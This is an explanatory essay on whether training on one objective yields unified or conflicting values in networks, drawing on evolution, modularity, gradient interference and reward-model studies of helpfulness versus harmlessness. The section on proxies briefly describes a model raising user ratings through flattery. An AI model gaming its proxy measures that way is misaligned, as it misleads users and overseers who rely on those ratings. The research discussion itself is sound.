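Gradient descent largely avoids Fisher's problem. If the loss is half the squared distance to the optimum in the same space, gradient descent moves straight toward the optimum, and a step with learning rate $\eta = 0.1$ removes 10% of the distance regardless of the number of dimensions. In $n$ dimensions, random mutation with the best possible step size removes on average about $0.2/n$ of the distance per attempt, which is 2% for $n = 10$ and 0.02% for $n = 1{,}000$. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as running the network once, however many weights it has.

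Unlike this round bowl, real losses curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, and the most steeply curved direction limits the size of the step. Even so, a network can adjust a billion weights at once without incurring anything like Orr's penalty, so one of the reasons for evolution to keep drives separate doesn't apply to it. However, the gradient is computed only from the examples in the current batch. In a context that the batch leaves out, a change to a shared weight is like a mutation, because it is made without regard to its effect there.

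Selection does not explain the whole difference. *Correspondence between Neuroevolution and Gradient Descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2021) studies nearly the simplest evolutionary procedure for a network, which adds a small random number to every weight and then uses the change in loss to decide whether to keep the result. The paper proves that, in the limit of small mutations, this procedure is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The noise cancels when averaged over many independent runs, leaving gradient descent. In simulations, the correspondence also appeared with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

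The reason is easiest to see in the strict version, where a mutation survives only if it lowers the loss $L$. If the random numbers have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average change in the weights $w$ per attempt is

$$\langle \Delta w \rangle = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{\nabla L}{|\nabla L|}.$$

Selection removes the mutations that go uphill but does not filter sideways movements, which cancel only when averaged over many runs. In a network with a million weights, a surviving mutation moves about $0.8\sigma$ downhill and about $1{,}000\sigma$ sideways. As in Fisher's problem, the curvature of the loss means that this sideways movement raises the loss enough to wipe out the gain, unless $\sigma$ is tiny.

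The theorem covers selection that acts directly on weights and against a fixed loss. Animal evolution meets neither condition. Genes shape behaviour indirectly, through a brain that develops and learns, many mutations are large, sex shuffles genomes, and the environment keeps changing. One or more of these differences probably explains why animals have separate drives.

### When selection produces modules

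Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous Evolution of Modularity and Network Motifs*, studied the effect of a changing environment by evolving logic circuits with four inputs. One goal was to report whether exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". Circuits that evolved towards a single fixed goal solved it with tangled wiring. When Kashtan and Alon switched between the goals every 20 generations, the circuits developed one module for each pair of inputs and a small part that combined the modules' outputs, so a few mutations were enough to adapt to the other goal. Switching between goals that had no subproblems in common did not produce this modular structure. Once the goal stopped changing, the modules tended to break down.

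These results match the module calculation above. An ancestral mouse population would have faced the same subproblems every year, such as finding food and avoiding being eaten, but in a mixture that changed, with food scarce in some years and predators numerous in others.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved modular networks without changing the goal. The task was to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. The small networks mixed the two halves together when selection favoured accuracy alone, but became much more modular and adapted faster to new tasks when it also penalised connections. Connections in a brain take up space, use energy and add delay, so this pressure applies to every animal with a brain in every generation. This explanation is simpler than one that relies on changing goals, because a modular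 network benefits immediately from having fewer connections.

Neither experiment modelled an animal's drives or learning within a lifetime. In both control conditions, selection for performance on one fixed goal, with no penalty on connections, produced tangled networks. Ordinary network training is close to those conditions, because the usual penalty on large weights shrinks them but doesn't limit the number of connections, and pretraining typically mixes its data instead of alternating between goals. Engineers could add a connection penalty or alternating goals to gradient descent. Judging by these simulations, the difference therefore depends more on what is being optimised, and under what conditions, than on the choice between mutations and gradients.

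### One picture, two networks

The best-known direct comparison of evolution and gradient descent uses pictures. Picbreeder was a website where people bred images without a set target. A user saw 15 images and picked favourites, and the site mutated and recombined the small networks that drew them. Each network took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour, so one picture showed everything the network could do.

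Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, took the Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rebuilt it in a conventional layered form. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull using 100,000 steps of gradient descent. The two pictures look the same, but the networks hardly resemble each other inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, left-right symmetry is absent from every layer before the last.

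In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth and changing another makes it wink, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network just distorts the picture. The bred networks for a butterfly and an apple differ from their trained copies in much the same way, and one weight in the bred apple network swings the stem from side to side. Using a more standard type of artificial neuron did not make the trained networks more orderly.

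Kumar and colleagues call the trained pattern a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that the network has several disconnected mechanisms where one could do the job, such as a separate way of drawing each side of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, with one mechanism for each regularity and separate mechanisms for independent features. A network that is unified in this sense could still keep hunger and fear entirely separate, as long as it had only one mechanism for each.

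Kumar and colleagues suggest that history explains the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the target image, and nothing in that process favored learning symmetry first.

This is weaker evidence about evolution than it seems. The breeders were people, who tend to like symmetry, and the best-known Picbreeder images are a few successes among a vast number of shapeless images. In an earlier experiment, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used the same type of evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The networks that succeeded had many more neurons and connections than the originals, a sign of the same fracturing. Kumar and colleagues conclude that having no fixed target may matter more than the choice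 of algorithm, which agrees with the control conditions in the modularity simulations. Picbreeder networks are also tiny, and each one draws a single picture and has no goals.

If large models are fractured in the same way, the argument for unification has a problem at its fourth and fifth steps. Training on one loss can change every weight and still leave a network with several mechanisms for the same job. A model might have two separate dispositions against forging records, one learned from examples about medical charts and the other from examples about safety inspections. These would be contextual values formed under a single loss.

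The evidence from language models is mixed. GPT-3, released in 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that this could mean the model had acquired one general method of adding, or just that its training data covered more cases. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, cite work that found orderly internal patterns for counting, colours and days of the week in language models. They also cite a test in which GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after rewording that kept the meaning the same. They suspect that models represent well-covered topics in a unified way and thinly covered ones in fragments. Inconsistent behaviour is poor evidence of fragmented representations, because a single mechanism that is too sensitive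 to wording would also produce it.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar view from philosophy. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at the edges, each accurate in its own region of the input. Freeborn argues that such networks can capture real regularities, but usually through many locally reliable fragments rather than a few general principles. He deliberately leaves language models for separate treatment.

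### Can gradient descent find the tidier network?

Three papers from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can at least move towards it. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw a picture, deleted one of each pair of neurons in the same layer that responded almost identically, and retrained what was left. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining neurons showed clearer and more symmetrical patterns. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained. Each picture also had its own best number of layers, and the benefit dropped off quickly with more or fewer.

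Do and colleagues scored their networks by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. A weight that barely affects the picture would also pass this test, so the score partly measures robustness. They studied only small, simple networks, because nobody knows what a unified solution would look like in a language model.

Sheppard and colleagues changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to squeeze the activity of the first through a middle layer of only two or four neurons and then reconstruct it, and they penalised the first network for activity that the second could not reconstruct:

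$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Irregular activity is hard to compress, so the penalty favours regular patterns. This is an exception to the rule that the loss ignores a network's internal organisation. Their butterfly networks became visibly more symmetrical, although the quality varied with the random starting weights and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

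The penalty also affected what a network learned. Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on half of all division problems modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96. Such networks often memorise their training problems long before they can solve new ones. With ordinary training and a penalty on large weights, the typical run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. Adding the most effective version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. Each step needed extra computation for the second network, and nobody has shown that the method works in a large model.

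*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) examines how a tidier network would behave under further training. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. (Lehman and Stanley also both worked on the Picbreeder comparison and the compression penalty, so these results come largely from one group.) They started with networks that computed the same function in different ways. They fine-tuned each network on part of its inputs towards a new pattern, then back to the old one, many times over. Then they measured the effect on the inputs they had left out.

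One of their functions was $y = |x|$, a V shape that is equally steep on both sides. Suppose a network has one weight for the steepness of the whole V, and training on the right side alone raises it from 1 to 1.2. The left side's steepness also rises to 1.2, and training the right side back to 1 restores both. A network with separate weights for the two sides would keep the left side's steepness at 1 throughout. In an entangled network, many weights affect both sides in unrelated ways, so training on the right distorts the left, and restoring the right does not undo the distortion.

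Lehman and Stanley found that the unified networks forgot substantially less than networks trained from scratch, both on the V shape and on Picbreeder images. This advantage depended on the new pattern being learned. Training on data that broke the symmetry could destroy the unified structure, and so could training on a V whose slope was too far from the old one, even though a V with any slope is symmetrical. The unified networks were designed by hand or came from Picbreeder, but Lehman and Stanley also trained fresh networks to copy their internal patterns, and those networks forgot less too.

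The same three possibilities apply to learned values. A developer might train a model to be stricter about forged medical records without mentioning safety inspections. If the model has one disposition against forgery, it becomes stricter about both. If it has two that share no weights, it treats inspections as before. If the two are entangled, its treatment of inspections changes in a way the developer neither chose nor tested. The case for unification fits the first model, and the prediction that contextual values survive fits the second. In the picture networks, ordinary gradient descent produced the entangled kind, in which training in one context disturbs the others without making them consistent.

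## Can a single objective produce a divided agent?

The argument for unification assumes that a system optimised for one purpose will have no parts that work against each other. That assumption can fail in at least three ways. A single objective may permit internal conflict, because a divided agent can score as well as an undivided one. It may favour conflict when memory, time or experience is limited. Ordinary gradient training on one loss may also produce conflict. This last claim matters most for language models and has the least evidence.

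### Conflict in an optimal design

Livnat and Pippenger (2006) show mathematically in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents* that, under natural physiological limits, the best decision-making structure for a single purpose can contain "selfish" agents in conflict with one another. Natural selection might therefore not remove the inner conflict that people and animals often seem to have, even though it looks wasteful.

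"Best" here means best among the structures a limited brain can have. A brain without limits could consider everything about its situation and choose the action with the highest expected fitness, so it would not need competing parts. In game theory, an agent is anything whose choices are consistent with pursuing some payoff, so a small part of a brain can count as one. Two such parts conflict when their payoffs rank the same outcomes differently.

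An invented case shows how a limit can favour division. An animal finds one of four fruits, worth 1, 3, 5 or 7 units of fitness, and smells one of four predators. Eating near the predator loses it 2, 4, 6 or 8 units, depending on which predator it is. Hiding neither gains nor loses fitness. The animal should eat only in the six of the sixteen combinations where the gain is larger than the loss. If it met each combination once and always chose correctly, it would gain 14 units in total.

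Now suppose the animal's brain can store only eight numbers. A table with one entry for each combination needs sixteen, so the animal has to treat some predators or some fruits as the same, and the most it can gain is 12. Two separate parts with four numbers each can do better. One always pushes for eating, with a strength equal to the fruit's value, and the other always pushes for hiding, with a strength equal to the predator's danger. If the stronger push wins, the animal gains the full 14.

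Calling these parts agents, rather than two terms in a single subtraction, would matter if they could change independently. A part that could exaggerate the value of fruit would control the animal's behavior more often, and the animal would be worse off. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013) study a related problem, in which brain systems compete for limited resources and each has private information about how much it needs. In their model, the best solution is for a coordinator to cap each system's resources.

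In his doctoral thesis, Humphrys describes a simulated creature with one part for finding food and another for hiding. Each part suggests an action and gives it a weight, and the creature takes the action with the highest weight. The hiding part makes the same suggestion with the same weight in every situation, yet the creature forages sensibly. A conventional program with one central set of instructions would produce the same behaviour, so a loss that scores only behaviour would give both the same score.

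This is enough to show that one objective permits a divided agent. Livnat and Pippenger's analysis goes further and finds that a divided structure can be the best one available. They also conclude that conflict can arise within a collective even if selection acts only on the collective as a whole. Such selection resembles a loss that scores only a network's final output. But their result concerns which structures are optimal, and it doesn't establish that a learning process would find them or how often the best structure is divided.

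### One learner against four

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested whether division helps an agent that has to learn. They simulated an animal on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different place. The animal had four internal levels, comparable to blood sugar or hydration. Each level started at 0.5, had a target of 5, fell by 0.004 at every step, and rose when the animal moved to a square with the matching resource. If the animal stayed in one place, it could satisfy one need while the others grew. The animal could see its four levels and the nearest squares, and it had a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

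In one version, a single network controlled the animal and learned from a combined reward. If $h_i$ is the level of need $i$, the total drive was

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} |5-h_i|^4},$$

and the reward at each step was the amount by which $D$ fell. The other version had four smaller networks, or modules. Each received the same inputs, but its reward depended on only one need, for which the formula reduces to $D_i = (5-h_i)^2$. The two versions had the same total number of weights, about 1.09 million.

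Every network estimated the value $Q$ of each possible move, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted rewards to come. The modular agent added the four estimates and normally made the move with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{4} Q_i(a).$$

Three modules that slightly favour going north can therefore outweigh one that strongly favours going south. Each module also learned by a standard method that estimates future rewards as if that module would choose every later move, although the other modules often determined the move. The four modules were thus separate learners, not just terms of one correct calculation.

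Dulberg and colleagues measured the four levels' average distance from their targets during the second half of the animal's life. They tuned the discount factor for the single network and used the same value for the modules, so this choice didn't favour the modular agent. They also varied the initial period of random exploration from one step to 10,000. The single network did better with more exploration, but after only one step the modular agent did at least as well as the best single networks.

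Another test used 50 agents of each kind. Halfway through each agent's life, one internal level was fixed at 20, a value the networks had never encountered. The modular agents kept the other three levels near their targets, while the single-network agents let them drift and did not clearly recover.

Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module learns from exploration driven by the others. When the animal looks for food, it passes through places that the module for water would not have chosen, and that module learns from them too. Each module may also be able to ignore information that doesn't concern its need, which would help it learn faster and make it less sensitive to irrelevant changes. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a journal article by the same team, also uses exploration and efficient representation to explain why the modular agent is robust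 to changing environments and a growing number of needs.

The combined reward may explain part of the difference in the test with the fixed level. That level was 15 units from its target and nothing the animal did could change it, but taken literally the formula for $D$ still includes it. Suppose the animal then brings another level from 2 units off target to 1, with the remaining two on target. The module responsible for that need gets a reward of 3, as before. The single network gets

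$$\sqrt{15^4+2^4}-\sqrt{15^4+1^4} \approx 0.03,$$

about a ninetieth of what it would have got without the fixed level. The single network might have drifted because its reward had almost vanished, whatever its internal structure. Rewarding it for reducing the sum of the four squared distances would have made for a fairer comparison.

Better exploration could probably close part of the gap, since the single network improved when it explored more. Engineers can also encourage exploration in other ways, such as rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. The effect of size is harder to predict. The two agents had equal numbers of weights, so the modular agent didn't win by being larger, but the 2022 comparison used only one size of each. A bigger network could represent more combinations of needs and places, but it still wouldn't learn about places the animal had never visited, and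 it would get the same tiny reward after one level became stuck.

These results support the idea that limits, mainly limited experience, can favour a divided agent. They aren't evidence that a single reward produces one, because Dulberg and colleagues built the four modules themselves and gave each its own reward. Their single network is closer to a language model, but the 2022 study only compared its behaviour with the modular agent's and didn't look for separate drives inside it.

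### Division as protection against damage

Separate parts can also protect an agent from harmful mutations. Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, compare two designs with three modules each. In the unitary design, the modules are fully connected and every mutation affects behaviour. In the modular design, two modules each recommend an action, and a third carries out whichever recommendation is closer to the action it favours. All three modules start out favouring the best action, so a mutation in only one of them doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

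Suppose each module has a 1% chance of being faulty. The unitary agent then goes wrong about 3% of the time. The modular agent goes wrong only if at least two modules are faulty, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Bisin and Iantchev prove that in a stable environment a population with the modular design eventually grows faster, even if the design saves no energy.

Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary design detects and responds to environmental changes more precisely but uses more energy. When the environment fluctuates, the modular design still wins, but only if its precision is above a critical level.

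In the numerical example, 63% of the population in a stable environment had modules that disagreed, but almost everyone still acted optimally. The disagreement was accumulated damage that selection could not remove because it didn't affect behavior, and it brought these individuals no benefit. An agent with three copies of the same aim would be equally well protected, and every modular agent starts out that way.

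Disagreement between modules became useful when the environment switched back and forth every generation. The share of individuals with conflicting modules rose to 78%, and between 45% and 90% of the population acted suboptimally in any one generation. Some of these individuals were already suited to the next environment, or needed fewer mutations to adapt to it. This benefits a varied population rather than each individual in it. A company that runs a million copies of one AI model gets no such benefit, because the copies all have the same weights.

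This protection matters little in gradient descent, since computers copy weights exactly. An update can still do damage in contexts outside the current batch, but the loss doesn't reward resistance to that damage unless the training data reveal it. Engineers can create a similar pressure with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. But dropout encourages backup copies, which need not have different goals.

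### Several proxies instead of one

A divided agent might also be safer when its objective is slightly wrong. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what one wants, as exam results are for education. A school that pursues only exam results may raise them by dropping everything that isn't examined. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, apply this idea to the brain. Eating, drinking and mating are each an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, and together they approximate it better than any of them does when pursued to excess. On this view, conflict between goals protects against pursuing one proxy too far, and addiction happens when the brain gets stuck on a single goal.

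Having several proxies helps only if they fail in different ways. If flattery raises both a model's user ratings and its score from a second model trained to imitate those ratings, using both scores offers little protection. How an agent combines its proxies also matters. If it adds them up and each can grow without limit, it may put all its effort into whichever is easiest to inflate.

Drives such as hunger avoid this because they weaken as the animal satisfies them. The squared distances in the grid experiment have the same property. Reducing a shortage from 4 units to 3 earns a reward of 7, while reducing one from 1 unit to 0 earns only 1. But a single reward can also have this property, as the combined formula for $D$ does. So the argument supports using several measures with diminishing returns, which a single-minded agent could pursue as parts of one aim.

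Kurth-Nelson and colleagues give a reason for keeping the parts separate. They argue that members of a group need time apart to develop different approaches, and cite evidence that people solve problems better if they work alone before combining their answers. If the same applies inside a network, training on mixed data with shared weights would tend to reduce the diversity that protects against a bad proxy. That would support the prediction of unification but make it look more dangerous. However, the paper is a short commentary that draws analogies between genes, brains and societies, with no test of the idea in a neural network.

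### Do the limits apply to a large network?

A large network may avoid many of the limits in these models. The animal in the fruit example gains nothing from division once it can store all sixteen combinations, and a language model has billions of weights and trains on far more data than the grid animals did. *Selection processes for subagents*, a forum post on how training might produce internal agents, gives a similar example in which the limit is time. An animal that can't yet tell how strong a predator is may need to prepare to fight and to flee at the same time, using separate machinery for each. With more time, it could use the same machinery to plan first one and then the other.

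But size doesn't remove every limit. With ten considerations of four levels each, a full table would need more than a million entries, while ten separate parts would need only forty numbers. A large network can compute how considerations combine instead of using a table, but dividing the problem is still an efficient solution. A reader commenting on the post adds that nobody can hold a complete future world in mind, so people's preferences attach to particular aspects of it. The same future can therefore seem attractive when they think about one aspect and repellent when they think about another. A bigger network could consider more aspects at once, but never all of them.

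Time is also somewhat limited, because a language model has a fixed number of layers for each token. This might favour working out alternatives in parallel. The model can relax the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers, so a model that reasons at length may need parallel planners less than one that responds immediately.

Internal conflict can also do an agent enough harm to create pressure for unity. *Why Not Subagents?*, which retracts part of an earlier essay, describes an agent with an incomplete ranking of pizzas. Whether it has anchovy or mushroom, it keeps what it has and never trades. The essay argues that such an agent can do better by its own preferences if it commits in advance to a more complete ranking.

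Suppose an agent has two parts and each can veto any trade. Half the offers give the first part 3 units and take 1 from the second, and the other half do the reverse. The part that would lose vetoes each offer, so the agent gains nothing. If both parts agree in advance to accept every offer, each gains an average of 1 unit per offer, and the agent behaves as if it had one aim. Gradient descent could produce the same change without an agreement, but only if the training data include such trades and the loss penalises refusing them.

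*Selection processes for subagents* uses a counting argument to suggest that ordinary training might create rival parts. Small circuits need fewer exact weights than large ones, so more of the possible networks contain them. Suppose each weight in a circuit has to fall within a particular tenth of its range. Four circuits of ten weights each then occupy $10^{-40}$ of all possible settings, while one circuit of sixty weights occupies $10^{-60}$. If four small circuits and a switch between them can do nearly the same job as one large circuit, training might be more likely to produce them. But gradient descent follows a path from its starting weights and doesn't pick networks at random, so the design that occupies more of the possible settings won't necessarily appear more often in trained networks.

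The post leaves open whether gradient descent favours separate parts, and proposes an experiment in which a network must prepare for a decision but receives the deciding fact only at its last layer. Researchers could then check whether the earlier layers had developed two separate planners or one that served both options. Two planners would show that a single loss can produce a divided network when time is limited. To count as rival values, they would also have to favour different outcomes when the network already had all the facts. The networks trained to draw skulls and butterflies had several mechanisms for one job, but none worked towards a different picture.

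## What happens when conflicting values share weights?

When two contexts share weights, a training step for one can also change behaviour in the other. This side effect is called *interference*. For a small step, the gradients of the two contexts are enough to predict it.

### The effect of one step

Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses in contexts A and B, and let $\theta$ stand for all the weights. A gradient step on A alone changes the weights by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\nabla L_A$. Any small change in the weights changes the loss in B by about $\nabla L_B\cdot\Delta\theta$, which multiplies the slope of $L_B$ for each weight by the change in that weight and adds up the results. Substituting the step for A gives

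$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B.$$

The step for A lowers the loss in B if the dot product of their gradients is positive and raises it if the dot product is negative. If the dot product is zero, the loss in B stays the same to a first approximation.

A weight that matters in only one context adds nothing to the dot product of the two contexts' slopes, because its slope in the other context is zero. Sharing weights makes interference possible but not certain, because the product can still be zero. For example, suppose two weights have slopes of 3 and 1 in context A, and 1 and −3 in context B. Both weights matter in both contexts, but the product is $(3)(1) + (1)(-3) = 0$.

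### A model with three weights

A toy model shows what can happen over many steps. It produces a score for each request and complies if the score is positive. Context A is a request for help with homework, and context B is a request for help with a scam. The scores are

$$s_A = w + a, \qquad s_B = w + b,$$

where $w$ is a shared weight, and $a$ and $b$ matter only when the cues for their own context are present. The loss in each context is the squared distance between the score and its target. At the start $w = 1$ and $a = b = 0$, so the model complies with both requests.

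Now a developer trains the model on scams alone, with a target of −1. The loss has the same slope with respect to $w$ and $b$, so gradient descent lowers both by the same amount. The score for scams has to fall by 2, so each weight falls by 1. This also lowers the score for homework from 1 to 0, although the training data contained no homework.

At the first step, the formula predicts no change in the homework loss. The homework score is exactly on its target of +1, so the gradient of its loss is zero and so is the product. But with $\eta = 0.1$, that step lowers $w$ to 0.6 and raises the homework loss from 0 to 0.16, entirely through $\eta^2$ terms that the formula omits. At the second step, the product is −1.92 and the formula predicts a further rise of 0.19, while the true rise is 0.25. A product of zero at the start of training therefore doesn't mean that a well-learned behaviour will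 survive it.

Suppose the developer notices the problem and trains on homework alone until its score is back at +1. The weights $w$ and $a$ each rise by 0.5, which moves the score for scams from −1 to −0.5. The model still refuses to help with scams, but half as firmly. The homework loss is now zero, so more training on homework changes nothing, however long it lasts. (A penalty on large weights would keep the weights moving. The usual loss for language models, $-\log p$, never quite reaches zero, so its updates would shrink instead of stopping.)

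If the developer keeps alternating, each round does less damage than the one before:

| Training | $w$ | $a$ | $b$ | Homework score | Scam score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Scams to −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Homework to +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Scams to −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −1 |
| Homework to +1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −1.25 | 1 | −0.875 |

The shared weight settles towards one third, and the cue-specific weights take over the difference between the two contexts.

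Joint training reaches this result directly. If all three weights start at zero and a single loss adds up the errors in both contexts, homework pushes $w$ up exactly as hard as scams push it down, so $w$ stays at zero while $a$ rises to 1 and $b$ falls to −1. The model learns two opposite dispositions from one loss, each triggered by its own cue. If it had only the weight $w$, both scores would stay at zero and it would learn neither disposition.

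In this model, a disposition weakens when the training data leave out its context. Using a single loss does not weaken the disposition, as long as the data cover both contexts and the network has some weights that distinguish them.

### Conflict between tasks trained together

Engineers met the same problem when they trained one network on several tasks at once. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

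$$\cos\phi = \frac{\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla L_B}{|\nabla L_A|\,|\nabla L_B|} < 0.$$

In the toy model's joint training, the cosine is −0.5 throughout, and the model still learns both dispositions perfectly. Yu and colleagues likewise argue that conflict does no harm by itself, because the average gradient still points downhill on the total loss. Conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and because of the curvature, the step helps the dominant task less and hurts the other task more than you would expect from their slopes alone.

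Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. When two gradients conflict, the method replaces $g_A$ with

$$g_A - \frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{|g_B|^2}\,g_B.$$

At the start of joint training in the toy model, the homework loss pushes $w$ and $a$ up by 2 units each. After the correction, it pushes $w$ up by 1, $a$ up by 2 and $b$ down by 1. The changes in $w$ and $b$ cancel in the scam context, so the homework step no longer has any effect there. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the method outperformed earlier approaches by more than 30 percentage points. But it has to compute a gradient for every context it protects, so it can't protect one the developer left out.

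Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because the model learns only from actions that it tries. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a learner with two situations and two actions, where the right action in each situation earns a reward. The learner has one weight for each situation and a shared bias towards one of the actions. This is the arrangement of the toy model, and the cosine is again −0.5. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the probabilities of the right action in the two situations, then

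$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2J_1^2(1-J_1)^2 - J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2),$$

and the same equation holds for $J_2$ with the labels swapped. Suppose the learner acts correctly half the time in the first situation and a tenth of the time in the second. Then $J_1$ rises at a rate of 0.10, while $J_2$ falls at a rate of 0.006. The better-learned behaviour suppresses the other until the learner has mastered it. Only then does the second behaviour start to improve, and it does so very slowly, because the learner now hardly ever tries the right action.

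In a typical run with eight situations, the learner picked up a few behaviours together and the rest one at a time, with longer and longer plateaus in between. The plateaus disappeared when Schaul and colleagues used supervised learning, even though the gradients conflicted just as much. Supervised learning shows the learner the right action whether or not the learner would have tried it.

Reinforcement learning could therefore make a network look single-minded for a while. In the two-situation model this doesn't last, because the only stable end point has both behaviours fully learned. But a developer who stopped training early would have a network that had learned only one of them. The effect should be milder in a language model that has already learned both behaviours from fine-tuning and only needs to adjust them. Schaul and colleagues also note that many complex reinforcement-learning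 tasks show no plateaus.

Conflict can also waste parts of a network. Teams of simulated agents often share a single network, into which each agent feeds its own observations. *GradPS* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found "futile neurons" in such networks, whose updates cancel because different agents push them in opposite directions. The weight $w$ is similarly futile during the toy model's joint training. This did no harm in the toy model, because training could adjust $a$ and $b$ instead, but in the shared networks the cancelled updates slowed learning and made the agents behave too much alike. Qin and colleagues fixed this by making several copies of each futile neuron and assigning each copy to a group of agents whose gradients conflict little.

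*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common practice of feeding in each agent's identity together with its observations makes the interference between agents worse. So even when a cue distinguishes two contexts, training won't necessarily use it to keep them apart. The conflict may also be narrower than it looks. *HPS* splits each gradient into a part that changes the direction of a neuron's weights and a part that changes their overall size. The agents' gradients conflicted mostly in the part that changes size, which means the agents needed neurons that respond to the same patterns but with different strengths.

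### Helpfulness and harmlessness in reward models

The closest test of conflicting values in shared weights comes from reward models, the scorers that imitate people's ratings. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 of them from small language models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Some learned only from comparisons about helpfulness, some only from comparisons about harmlessness, and some from both. Each comparison pairs an answer that a person preferred with one that the person rejected, and the loss is

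$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where $r$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of 2 points for the preferred answer gives a loss of 0.13, and a deficit of 2 points gives a loss of 2.13.

One of their tests has some requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. The average accuracies were:

| Training data | Should refuse | Should answer |
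|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

Tanwar and Atanasova stress that the mixed models often do worse than the specialists, and here they score below the specialist in each half of the test. But a model that ignored the request and preferred refusals at some fixed rate would have scores that add up to 100% across the two halves. The specialists' scores add up to 104% and 103%, so they barely distinguish the requests, while the mixed models' scores add up to 150%. Training on both aims with one loss taught the mixed models to prefer refusal in one context and an answer in another, as joint training did in the toy model.

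Mixed training preserved simple refusals better than finer judgements, and on other tests the mixed models lost much of what the harmlessness models had learned. On a set of questions that a model should not answer, accuracy was 89% after harmlessness training and 31% after mixed training. On one of the tests where the worse answer only looks helpful, the harmlessness models scored 74%, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 21%.

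To find out why, Tanwar and Atanasova measured each neuron's average activity when a specialist read the data for its own aim, and selected the most active 10%. They then *ablated* these neurons, setting their activity to zero. In the harmlessness models, this cut accuracy by 22 to 30 points on six safety tests where the cautious choice was right. On the two tests that reward answering, accuracy rose by 25 and 27 points. Ablation in the helpfulness models produced the opposite pattern.

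Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that the neurons promote one aim and suppress the other. But nearly all of these changes moved accuracy towards the level of guessing, and any damage that made the models choose more randomly would have the same effect. The models' scores for good and bad answers also moved closer together after ablation, as one would expect if the models had become less sure.

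The neurons selected for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Randomly chosen sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered average accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while ablating the neurons specific to either aim lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as each of the others at 50% overlap, but that difference is too small to explain the result. However, the method selects neurons for being active, so a neuron that responds to almost any text could appear in both sets, and removing it would harm performance on all the tests.

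*Patching* gives better evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity into a mixed model, once from a helpfulness model and once from a harmlessness model, and compared the effects on each test. They scored a test +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the shared neurons averaged −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tests, the averages were hardly different, at −0.04 and +0.09.

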